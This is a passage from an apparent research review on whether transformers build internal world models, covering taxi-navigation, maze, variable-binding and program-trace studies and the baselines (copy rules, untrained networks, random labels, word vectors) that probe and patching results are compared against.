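Vafa and colleagues concluded that their taxi models were "very far from recovering the true street map". *World Modeling in Transformers*, published in September 2026, disputes this for the random-walk model after examining its activations.

The researchers computed a code for each intersection by averaging the model's activations over many visits to it and subtracting the overall average. They then read the taxi's position by finding the code that best matched the current activations. On new rides, this was correct at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections.

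The researchers then tested whether the model uses these codes. Suppose the taxi is one move west of its goal, so the right move is east. They subtract the code for the taxi's intersection and add the code for the one just south of the goal. If the model uses the codes, it should choose north. In 200 such tests, the edited model made the predicted move 93% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and adding the codes of random intersections produced the move only 8% of the time. In a larger set of nearly 25,000 tests, this "teleportation" worked in most cases for 94.0% of the intersections.

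The model also encodes which streets connect the intersections. The researchers trained probes to predict where each possible move would lead, and the probes predicted the correct intersection 89.2% of the time for starting points excluded from their training data.

The model keeps a running record of its position. Erasing the codes for its past positions lowered the accuracy of reading its current position from 99.8% to 14.8%, while erasing the past moves left accuracy at 99.0%. A simulator similarly uses the last intersection and the latest move to find the next intersection, whereas the piece-following rule in chess goes back through the whole list of moves.

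A taxi has to choose among the legal exits at each intersection. For this, the model has what the researchers call a goal compass, a part of its activations that encodes the direction from the current intersection to the destination. They could read this direction with a median error of 18.1°. When they set the compass to a direction they chose, the model's route over the next 12 moves followed it, also with a median error of 18.1°. When they removed the compass, at least 99.5% of moves were still legal, but for rides that began 18 to 32 moves from the destination, the share that reached it fell from 94% to 23%.

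The compass closely resembles the head-for-the-goal rule. The model seems to use a map to find the legal exits and the compass to choose among them, so evidence that it uses this heuristic isn't evidence that it lacks a map.

### Intersections with the same exits

The model fits the codes for more than 4,500 intersections into about 244 dimensions, so the codes overlap. Intersections with the same legal exits tend to have similar codes. The researchers sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their exits and averaged the codes in each group. For 91% of intersections, the code was closest to the average of its own group.

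This arrangement limits the damage when the model mistakes one intersection for another. If both have exits to the north and east, a move in either direction is legal at both, and the model can often correct its position a few moves later. A legality score can therefore miss errors about where the taxi is.

Baumgartner and colleagues saw similar grouping in the last layers of their random-walk model. Places along the edges of the grid formed groups by available moves, and the four central places, which have exits in every direction, formed a single group.

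In the taxi task, a model can learn the exits before it can tell intersections apart. *World Modeling in Transformers* tracked a smaller model as it trained on random walks. After 1,500 training steps, its codes gave the exact set of legal exits for 87% of intersections, but researchers could reliably read the taxi's position from them at only 9%. Only 3% of long test rides stayed on real streets. After 300,000 steps, researchers could reliably read the position at 99.6% of intersections, and 95% of rides stayed on real streets.

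### How a model with a good map leaves the streets

If the random-walk model has an accurate map, the strange map of Manhattan reconstructed from its routes needs another explanation. Vafa and colleagues had considered whether a few errors were distorting an otherwise accurate map. They took routes from a simulator with the true map and randomly changed some directions at the model's error rate. The map they reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one than the map from the model's routes.

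But according to *World Modeling in Transformers*, the model's errors happen mostly when it loses track of the taxi's position. The rides used to rebuild the map have a median of 32 moves between origin and destination, compared with nine in the training data. The routes also wander, as random walks do, so the taxi is often still far from its destination late in the ride. Under these conditions, the model's signal for the current position weakens, and the overlapping codes of other intersections interfere. The model may then choose an exit that exists at one of those intersections but not at the taxi's true location.

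Positions at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the goal made up 5.4% of the positions in these tests but accounted for 57.4% of the illegal moves. Such positions make up only 0.1% of those in training.

A better baseline for the reconstructed map would be a simulator that has the true map but sometimes mistakes the taxi's location for a similar intersection. If a map reconstructed from the simulator's routes were equally tangled, the tangle would be poor evidence that the model's own map was wrong. Nobody appears to have run this baseline.

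The researchers tested their explanation by adding the code for the correct intersection after every move. The share of long rides with an illegal move fell from 8.5% to 2.7%, so a weak position signal explains about two thirds of those rides. The compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691, only about a third of the way to a perfect score. The success rate on detours that took the model's least likely legal turn rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, closing about a quarter of the gap to 100%. Other weaknesses, or limits of this correction, must explain the rest.

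The compression score also depends heavily on what happens after the two routes meet. The researchers examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the compression test, they read the same, correct position from the model after both routes. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. A low score can therefore mean that the model loses track of its position later, even if it correctly represented both routes as ending at the same intersection.

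The behavioural tests by Vafa and colleagues establish that a nearly perfect legality score doesn't guarantee reliable navigation, and the reply doesn't change that. But their claim about the street map is much weaker for the random-walk model, because the internal evidence shows that this model has an accurate map and uses it.

### The shortest-path model has a compass but a poor map

*World Modeling in Transformers* ran the same internal tests on the model trained on shortest paths:

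| Measure | Shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections where position is reliably readable | 12.7% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleportation usually works | 14.9% | 94.0% |
| Probe predicts where a move leads | 23.5% | 89.2% |
| Exact set of legal exits readable | 18.1% | 99.4% |
| Error when steering with the compass | 25.8° | 18.1° |
| Success with detours to the least likely legal turn | 0.0% | 63.1% |

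The shortest-path model represents direction better than chance, which would give an average error of 90°. The rest of its map is poor, since its codes give the right set of exits for only 18.1% of intersections, compared with 9.6% from always guessing the most common set.

The first row of the table may understate how much this model encodes about its position. In a separate experiment, averaged activations identified the current intersection 53.9% of the time, but a trained probe did so 92.3% of the time, close to the 91% that Vafa and colleagues found. The model may not use this information in the form that the probe reads, however. When the researchers used the probe's directions for teleportation, the success rate was only 20.5%, compared with 35.5% using the averages and 2.5% with no edit.

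This is the taxi model for which a heuristic baseline would be most informative. Its top predictions are almost always legal on ordinary routes, yet it can't recover from a detour, and no one has found a good map inside it. Heading for the goal, continuing straight and copying common exits might together explain much of its legality score. If those rules scored nearly as well as the model on ordinary routes and also failed after a single detour, they would be a good candidate explanation of its behaviour. They would be a weaker explanation of the random-walk model, whose predictions change as expected when researchers edit its position.

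### Mazes with the map in the prompt

Maze-solving models get their map in the prompt, which lists every pair of connected squares, followed by the start and the target. The model then has to write out the path. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) showed that probes could reconstruct most of a maze from the activations at the single token just before the path begins.

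Their models didn't always follow that maze. One model, trained only on mazes without forks, reached the target 94.5% of the time on mazes with forks, but only 37.5% of its paths were valid, because many went through walls. A rule that heads for the goal and ignores walls would fail in the same way. A larger model trained on mazes with forks reached the target 99.2% of the time, and 84.0% of its paths were valid.

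In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) tested whether maze models use their internal maps. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that represent individual connections between squares. When they switched on the feature for a connection that wasn't in the maze, the model often produced a path as if that connection existed.

Adding connections worked better than removing them. Removal failed for one of the two models because the test mazes listed more connections than that model had learned to handle, so it couldn't solve them even before the edit.

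These edits are good evidence that the models use an internal map, but the models had to infer little to build it. Every connection appears in the prompt, so the map wouldn't count as "learned" under the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. The taxi model had a harder task, because no single route lists the streets of Manhattan.

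## Program traces: following variables or guessing from position

A short program, like a maze prompt, contains every fact needed to solve the task. A model can find the value of a variable by following the right assignments and ignoring the rest, or it can use a rule that often produces the right number without following them. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a model that first guessed from position and later learned to follow variables.

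### Following a variable back to its number

Each of their programs has 17 lines. The first 16 assign either a digit or an earlier variable to one of 26 letters, and the last line asks for the value of one variable. Here is a shorter program of the same kind:

```
a = 4
k = 7
b = a
m = k
c = b
p = 2
#c:
```

The correct method works backwards from the query. Line 5 sets c to b, line 3 sets b to a, and line 1 sets a to 4, so the answer is 4. This chain has three assignments, and the chains in the training data have one to four. The lines for k, m and p are distractors, which don't affect c. A distractor can also branch off the queried chain, as "d = b" would here.

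The two position rules are much simpler. The line-1 rule answers with the number on line 1, and the line-2 rule with the number on line 2, if there is one. Neither rule reads the query, so their answers stay the same when the last line asks for a different variable:

| Query | Chain | Correct answer | Line-1 rule | Line-2 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | c → b → a → 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| m | m → k → 7 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
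| p | p → 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The way Wu and colleagues generated their programs makes a digit from an early line a good guess for the answer. Line 1 always contains a digit, because there is no earlier variable to refer to. Each later line has a 30% chance of containing a digit and a 70% chance of referring to an earlier variable. The generator chooses that variable with a probability proportional to the cube of its chain's length, so a chain of two assignments is eight times as likely to grow as a chain of one. Chains that begin on line 1 can start growing first, and the weighting then makes them more likely to keep growing. The generator chooses the queried variable with the same weights, so the answer is often the digit at the start of one of the oldest chains.

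The researchers also balanced the data so that the four chain lengths were equally common. This limits the advantage of early lines, since the number in a one-step chain can be anywhere in the program. With simpler sampling, models could also find the answer by picking the longest chain, so the researchers had already introduced the cubic weighting to give most programs several long chains.

### Three phases of training

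The model is a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million weights. During the first 800 training steps, it learned that the answer is a digit, but it answered only about 12% of the test programs correctly, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing a digit at random.

Accuracy then jumped to 56% and stayed near that level until about step 14,000. In this phase, the model was right more than 90% of the time when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% when it was on line 2. In the third phase, accuracy rose to 99% and eventually passed 99.9%, wherever the answer was and however long the chain. Five more training runs with different random seeds went through the same phases. In another run, the researchers left a tenth of the combinations of variable and digit out of the training data, and the results were almost the same, so the model had not simply memorised which digit goes with which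 letter.

If 12% counts as chance, the second-phase score achieves (56 − 12)/(99.9 − 12), or about half, of the final model's gain over chance. However, 56% is the model's own score while it relied on the line rules. The rules run separately could score higher or lower, because the model may have applied them unreliably or combined them with other guesses.

Wu and colleagues don't report a separate score for either rule, but their figures imply that the line-1 rule would score at most about 66%. If the model got at least 90% of the line-1 programs right and 56% of all programs right, line-1 programs can make up at most 62% of the test set. The line-1 rule answers all of those correctly, along with about a tenth of the others by coincidence. A baseline that combined the two line rules would need a way to choose between them when they disagree, as they do in the example above.

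### The line-1 rule in the finished model

To see how the finished model finds its answers, the researchers used patching, which inserts activations from a run on a different input. In the example, they might change the 4 on line 1 to a 9, run the model on both versions, and copy the activations at one token and layer from the changed version's run into the original's. If the model now answers 9, those activations contain the number it uses to answer.

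When the answer was not on either of the first two lines, the number moved along the chain. It appeared on the right-hand side of each successive assignment in layers 6 to 9 and reached the queried variable by layer 10. One attention head helped with both the second and third steps of the chain, which suggests the model reuses part of its mechanism instead of learning each step separately.

When the answer was on line 1, the model often moved the number directly to the colon at the end of the program within the first two layers. Patching the colon's activations in those layers changed the answer more than 80% of the time, from the second phase of training to the end. The finished model therefore still uses the line-1 rule and overrides it when the answer is elsewhere. The same test showed that the model used the line-2 rule early in training, but chain-following later replaced it.

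Tests on unfamiliar programs show that the model kept its line-1 rule. The researchers tested the finished model on programs of 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when it was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. A handwritten line-1 rule would find the number on line 1 in a program of any length, so the model's version must depend on the layout of the training programs. The model also handled chains of up to 13 assignments well when the answer was further down the program, but less well when it was on line 1.

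The model follows chains without storing a complete table of variables in any one place, as far as linear probes can detect. After each line, the probes predicted the value of every variable from the activations. At the best layer, they gave the right value for 30.9% of assigned variables and the complete table for 8.9% of program states. The 8.9% is weak evidence of a stored table, because the state after line 1 contains only one assigned variable. If the test covered all 16 lines equally, a probe that got only that state right would score 6.3%.

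The model reads from left to right, so its activations at one line can't depend on a later query. This counts against Wu and colleagues' suggestion that the model tracks only the variables it needs. The patching results therefore suggest that each line stores its own variable's value, and that the model uses the query to select one of these values at the end. The state would then be spread across the program, and a probe trained to read the whole table from one place would miss it.

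### Parity narrows the answer without giving it

A heuristic can help a model find the answer even if it would almost never find it alone. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers to give the order of several objects after a series of reshuffles. Any reshuffle can be done as a series of swaps, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is odd or even. The parity of the final order depends only on how many of the reshuffles were odd, not on when they happened.

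Suppose three objects start in the order ABC. Swapping the first two gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. Any two odd reshuffles lead to ABC, BCA or CAB, never to the other three orders. With five objects, knowing whether the total number of swaps is odd or even narrows 120 possible orders to 60. A baseline that guessed among those 60 would be right 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a blind guess. It would recover less than 1% of a perfect model's performance above chance.

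Yet some of the trained models do compute parity in their first few layers, then use a more exact procedure to choose among the remaining orders. Other models use only the exact procedure, which combines neighbouring reshuffles into progressively larger groups. One layer combines reshuffles into pairs, the next combines those pairs into groups of four, and so on, so 128 reshuffles need about seven layers. The model doesn't have to work out the order of the objects after each reshuffle in turn.

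The method a model learned varied between training runs. Models that used parity sometimes did worse on long sequences because they had trouble carrying out the second stage reliably. Li, Guo and Andreas could steer models towards either method by first training them on a task that encouraged or discouraged the use of parity.

### Copying the previous state

Some tests require a model to give the value of every variable after each line of a program. A simple heuristic is to copy the previous state and ignore the line that has just run. The trace below has five variables, a to e, which start as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each line changes one of them.

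| Line run | True values of a–e afterwards | Copied prediction | Values right |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = a + e | 1, 6, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 of 5 |
| d = c | 1, 6, 3, 3, 5 | 1, 6, 3, 4, 5 | 4 of 5 |
| a = b − 4 | 2, 6, 3, 3, 5 | 1, 6, 3, 3, 5 | 4 of 5 |

Copying gets 12 of the 15 values right, or 80%, but never gets a complete state right. With 20 variables, it would get 95% of the values right and still no complete state. These figures assume that the rule receives the true state before each line. If it receives only the starting values, it predicts 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 after every line and gets 9 of the 15 values right, or 60%.

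Copying can still succeed when complete states are required. In real programs, many lines change no variable, such as a line that only checks a condition, and copying gets the complete state right on those lines. A researcher can account for this by also reporting accuracy on just the values that each line changed, all of which copying gets wrong.

### Beakers and boxes

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) studied two language models, BART and T5, using texts that describe the contents of several beakers and then give instructions to pour, drain or mix them. The study used linear probes to predict each beaker's final contents from the models' activations at the words that first described it. A copy baseline predicted that every beaker still had its initial contents.

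| Predictor | Beakers right | Complete states right |
|---|---|---|
| Most common final contents | 32.4% | 0.0% |
| Initial contents copied | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% |
| Probe on BART | 75.0% | 7.6% |
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% |

Copying comes within 13 points of the best probe on individual beakers but gets no complete states right. The probe's 14.3% on complete states is therefore better evidence that T5 encodes some of the changes, although the probe failed to recover most states.

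The researchers also used texts from a simple adventure game in which a player moves objects around rooms. For individual objects, guessing the most common final state scored 81.8% and copying scored 74.1%. Copying did better on complete states, scoring 9.7% against 1.8%. The T5 probe scored 96.9% on individual objects and 53.8% on complete states. If the researchers had tested only one of the two rules, they would have understated how well a heuristic can do on one of the measures.

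They then edited the models' activations. One text described emptying the first beaker, and another described emptying the second. The researchers took the second beaker's activations from the second text and inserted them into those of the first text, creating a situation that neither text described, with both beakers empty. T5 then wrote an instruction consistent with this situation 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% without the edit. For BART, the figures were 57.7% and 20.4%.

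Later work was more critical of the probe scores. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) cites Kim and Schuster (2023), who found that most of the reported accuracy came from trivial cases. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tested language models on the beaker texts using their predictions instead of probes, and got results that contradicted those of Li, Nye and Andreas.

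Kim and Schuster's test describes the contents of seven boxes and then up to 12 operations that change them. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) uses this test and separates the results by how many operations affected the box the model is asked about. If none did, copying from the initial description gives the right answer.

Models can do more than copy on this test. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) summarises the results as a real but limited ability to follow several changes, which training on code improves considerably. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* found that sufficiently large language models were more accurate than people on more natural stories.

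### Programs for a robot

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, studied a model that writes programs in Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. The programs use five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each of the 500,000 training examples shows five pairs of starting and final grids, followed by a program that turns each starting grid into its final one. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new examples.

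The training text never shows the intermediate grids. Probes were still able to recover information about the robot's direction, its displacement from the start and whether it faced an obstacle, using the model's activations as it wrote each command. The strongest probe, a small network, had a combined score of 82.3%, compared with 63.2% for a linear probe.

The probes might have computed the positions and directions themselves from a record of the grids and commands in the activations. To test this, the researchers changed what the commands meant and ran the same programs again. They then trained new probes to read the new positions and directions from the original activations. If the activations held only such a record, probes should learn the new meanings about as easily as the old ones.

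| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Network with one layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Network with two layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Scores fell in every case, which Jin and Rinard take as evidence that the model encodes the robot's actual state. The drop in the last column is hard to interpret, though, because the two marker commands, which originally never affect the robot's direction or position, both make it turn under the new meanings. The robot's state therefore changes more often and would probably be harder to predict with any method.

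Swapping left and right is a fairer comparison because it mostly mirrors the robot's path. The strongest probe lost only 1.7 points. A small drop is expected if the activations encode the robot's state, since the mirrored state is easy to work out from the original. But the result grids in the prompt, which show where the robot ends up under the original meanings, may also have helped the original probes. The control is therefore evidence against the idea that the activations record only the commands, but weaker evidence against the idea that they record both the commands and the grids.

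Jin and Rinard also report a copy baseline for the robot's future states. One command ahead, copying the true current state scored 83.9%, more than the best probe's 79.2%. Two commands ahead, the probe was slightly better, with 77.3% against 75.6%. The baseline is demanding because it uses the true current state, while the probe uses only activations. The probe's accuracy declined more slowly, which suggests that the activations contain some information about commands the model has yet to write.

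A state that hardly changes can inflate a probe's score, as happened early in training. About a fifth of the way through, the model answered every prompt with the same program, which made the robot pick up a marker nine times. The robot never moved, so the probes had almost nothing to learn. In this early period, they did about equally well with the original and swapped meanings, so under the control the model correctly got no credit for their scores.

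### Models trained on real execution traces

Other researchers have trained language models on traces of ordinary Python programs. In *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) tested how well Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose language model, could predict a program's state after a single bytecode instruction, one of the small steps into which Python divides each line. Without training on traces, the model got the variables right 80.4% of the time but the full state only 2.8%, a gap much like the one in the five-variable trace.

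Single instructions mostly change the stack, where Python keeps temporary values, and seldom change the named variables. The model predicted the stack correctly only 5.8% of the time. When predicting the state after a whole line, its accuracy on variables fell to 26.9%. Training on traces raised the full-state score to 98.8% for single instructions and 96.3% for whole lines. Copying the variables would not explain the 98.8%, since the stack also has to be right.

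The same study tried a format in which the model writes only the variables that have changed. On functions with nested loops, models using this format predicted the final output correctly 77.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for models that wrote out every variable. The improvement may be because leaving out unchanged values shortens the traces.

*CWM* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta, trained partly on traces of more than 120 million Python functions. The name stands for "code world model", where "world model" means an explicit simulator. The model writes out each line of the program as it runs, along with the values of the variables. An ellipsis replaces any value that hasn't changed, so the traces already use a form of copying.

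On two sets of test functions, CWM got 98.1% and 97.9% of the variables' names and values right, and 96.9% and 96.4% of the complete states. CWM clearly learned something about running programs from its training. In a comparison of smaller models, adding Python traces to the training data raised accuracy on final outputs from 44.6% to 73.9%. But the trace scores include the ellipses that stand for unchanged values, so they don't show how accurate the model is on values that change.

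*CWM* does include a constant baseline for another task, deciding whether a program will ever stop. Half of the 230 test programs stop, so answering "yes" every time scores 50%. The model scored only 37% when it answered immediately, but 94% when it could reason first.

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) analyzes CWM's errors using a test in which each line of a program reassigns five variables at once, in a new order. If the values are all different and the order is random, copying gets only one value in five right on average and the complete state one time in 120. CWM's accuracy on the final state collapsed beyond 64 lines. Most of the failures began when the model wrote the wrong next line of the program, after which even correct updates led to the wrong state.

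When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, CWM still had the right final state 90% of the time after 128 lines. If errors were independent, that would require about 99.9% accuracy per line. This result is much better evidence of state tracking than high average accuracy over variables that mostly stay the same. But the task is easier than the reshuffling task in Li, Guo and Andreas, because CWM writes down the state after every line and can read it back.

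*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) tests whether models can predict a program's final output, or the values of certain variables at a checkpoint, from the program and its input without running code. In one example, the model must give three values after 501 passes through a loop. The best of the seven model settings tested, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning, correctly predicted 93.0% of final outputs on shorter runs and 77.0% on longer ones. It got all the requested values right 65.5% of the time inside the loop and 63.5% just after it.

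The benchmark requires at least one important value to change between the two checkpoints, so copying the answer from one to the other always fails. Even so, a correct answer doesn't prove that a model followed the program step by step. It might have recognised a familiar algorithm or found a formula for the result. According to the study, accuracy alone can't distinguish these methods.

Only two of the studies below report a copy baseline:

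| Study | What it scores | Copy baseline with these scores |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Nye and Andreas | Individual entities and complete states | Yes, from the initial state |
| Jin and Rinard | Three features of the robot's state, combined | Yes, for future states |
| Wu and colleagues | Final answers; variables and complete states for probes | No |
| Armengol-Estapé and colleagues | Variables, full states and final outputs | No |
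| *CWM* | Names and values, complete states and final outputs | No |
| Rahmani | Final outputs and complete final states | No |
| *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* | Final outputs and complete checkpoint states | No |

The missing baseline matters most for CWM's trace scores, and the trace format makes this baseline easy to add. A script could write an ellipsis for every variable already in the trace and count how many values and complete states it gets right. Some complete states would match, because the published examples include steps where no variable changes.

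## Baselines for what probes read from a model's activations

A copy baseline tests a model's written answers. Much of the evidence for world models comes from probes, whose scores need a separate baseline. A probe may read the colour of D4 correctly because the model computed it, or because the probe can easily compute it from traces of the input that remain in the activations.

Researchers have four main controls for this. Each one changes a single part of the probing experiment and keeps the rest:

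| Control | What stays the same | What changes | What a large gap suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Input, architecture, labels, type of probe | The weights are random | Training made the fact easier to read |
| Random labels | Activations, type of probe | The labels are arbitrary | The probe did not simply memorise its answers |
| Raw or handcrafted features | Labels, type of probe | Features of the history replace the activations | The network computed more than those features |
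| Static word vectors | Labels, type of probe | One fixed vector per word replaces the activations | The network added something to word associations |

### What an untrained network already contains

Li and colleagues trained the same probes on Othello-GPT and on a copy with random weights. These are the error rates for reading a square as black, white or empty, at the best layer of each network:

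| Network | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

With the original labels, training the model helps the probe with a hidden layer far more than the linear probe, which improves by only about six points. This changes when the labels are "mine" and "yours".

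Even the random network does far better than always guessing "empty", which is wrong about 53% of the time. (A footnote in the study gives this error rate as 47%, which appears to be the share of squares that are empty.) It does better because it still receives the moves. It assigns each of the 60 moves a random vector of 512 numbers, and random vectors of that size are nearly perpendicular to each other. Its attention layers then mix the vectors of earlier moves in roughly arbitrary proportions. After "C4, C3", the activations are roughly a weighted sum that includes the vectors for C4 and C3, so a probe can learn to detect each vector and classify those squares as occupied.

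Occupancy alone accounts for almost all of the untrained network's score. About 53% of squares are occupied on average, so a probe that identified every occupied square but guessed the disc colours at random would be wrong on about 26.5% of squares. The untrained network is therefore a baseline for detecting where discs are, but it hardly tests whether simple rules could also determine their colours.

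This floor depends on how well the researcher trains the control probe. Nanda and colleagues report that a linear probe on a random network was right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with 71% to 73% in the earlier study. Their score is hard to accept as a floor, because always answering "empty" would be right about 47% of the time. They also report a better baseline, which predicts each square's most common contents at that point in the game, based on 60,000 training games. It was right 61.8% of the time, while their best linear probe on the trained model was right 99.6% of the time.

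In chess, Karvonen used the same control on a probe for player skill, which had to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger trained model and 69.3% on a random one, so a good part of the evidence about skill was already available from the moves. In an earlier version of the test, which predicted the exact rating, the random network compared even better with the trained one because most players had similar ratings. The average error was 215 rating points for the random network and 150 for the trained one.

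### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to measure how much a probe can memorise. They studied ELMo, a language model whose vector for each word depends on the sentence, and trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, using 45 tags. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as a verb. The random tags follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe can only learn them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

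| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network on ELMo's basic word vectors | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The two probes on layer 1 are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with a hidden layer can also memorise nearly all the random tags, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking that probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

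The table's two controls also support different conclusions about layer 2. Layer 2 beats the untrained network by only 0.3 points, so training seems to have added almost nothing. But random tags are much harder to learn from layer 2, which suggests that individual words are harder to identify there. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on layer 2 relies less on recognising words and more on something ELMo learned about their roles.

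Two papers object to using random labels as a control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike language. A real tagger has to decide whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence, but in the control task "love" always has the same tag, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. The accuracy dropped substantially on a random model, so it also depends on how easily the probe can identify each word from the activations. A low control score may therefore be due to the activations as much as to the probe's limited ability to memorise.

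A more basic problem for world-model claims is that a probe can be highly selective and still read something trivial. Nanda and colleagues' probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones 98.9% of the time after the model's first attention step, when the model had done little more than gather the earlier moves. A linear probe would presumably do much worse on random labels for whole games, but that wouldn't show that representing occupancy was difficult for the model.

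Researchers can design random labels to test whether a probe relies on a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to separate successful from failed states in a model's step-by-step reasoning. States at some positions succeed more often than others, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. One control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but made the individual labels meaningless. The real probes scored higher than this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. In Othello, a similar control would shuffle the contents of a square among games at the same move number.

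### Probing the history itself

Training a probe on the model's input is the most direct way to find out whether a fact is easy to compute from that input. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) did this for AlphaZero, which receives the board as input, and found that probes predicted many chess concepts more accurately from the network's activations than from its input.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used the same control on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For each square of the grid, a linear probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Probes on the agent's activations did far better than probes on the raw board. The smallest raw-board probe received only the contents of that square, which are a poor guide to future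 pushes, while the activations there can include information from elsewhere on the board. The gap therefore shows that the agent had gathered and processed information from other squares. A harder baseline would be a simple rule, such as pushing every box towards the nearest target.

Raw input can contain more of the state than it seems to. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg illustrate this with a theorem by Takens about systems that change smoothly over time. Suppose that *n* numbers describe the full state, but an observer records only one number at each step. Under mild conditions, any 2*n* + 1 consecutive records are enough to reconstruct a smoothly distorted copy of the full state. A pendulum's state, for example, consists of its angle and its speed. The speed can be worked out from the differences between successive angles, so it would be unsurprising to find both quantities in a network trained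 on angles.

The probes on the raw input and on the activations should also be comparable in size. An Othello history written as 60 moves with 60 possible tokens each takes up 3,600 numbers, so a linear probe on it would have about seven times as many weights to fit as a linear probe on the 512 activations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest passing the input through a random function whose output is the same size as the activations, then training the probe on that output. An untrained network is one such function.

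A harder comparison would first use a handwritten rule to estimate the board from the move history, then give the probe that estimate. The no-flip rule, for instance, colours each disc by who played it. This is hard for a linear probe to extract from the moves because it depends on both the move and its place in the sequence. A probe given the no-flip board would already have these colours and could learn which squares usually change colour later. The last-flip board would also include the latest captures.

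Garg's classifiers come close to this. They reached 80% accuracy without simulating any flips, compared with 71% to 75% for Li and colleagues' probes on an untrained, random network. Li and colleagues' linear probe on the trained model was also about 80% accurate. It beat the probes on the untrained network but not the handcrafted features, so on its own it would be poor evidence that the model tracks flips. Their probe with a hidden layer reached 98.3%, 18 points above Garg's classifiers.

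The same method suits the taxi models. Probes can recover the current intersection from the models' activations, but the origin and a count of the moves in each direction already give a rough position. In chess, the patched piece-following rule gives the exact board, so no probe could beat it. A handcrafted baseline is informative only if the researcher reports how much of the state its features contain.

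### A world map from word vectors

For models trained on ordinary text, researchers can use static word vectors as the baseline. An algorithm such as GloVe or Word2Vec gives each word a fixed list of numbers, learned from the words that tend to appear near it. "Paris" therefore has the same vector in every sentence. A longer name usually gets the average of its words' vectors, regardless of their order.

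The best-known target for this control is Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude and each figure's year of death. They scored the probes with R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always predicts the average. Probes on the largest model scored 0.91 for places and 0.84 for years of death. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that such models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

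*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis with static word vectors in place of Llama-2's activations. Averaged word vectors scored between 0.50 and 0.59 on places and between 0.42 and 0.57 on years of death. The vectors can do this because words carry regional associations. Vectors for the names of eastern places are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while vectors for the names of western places are closer to those for American universities such as UCLA and Purdue.

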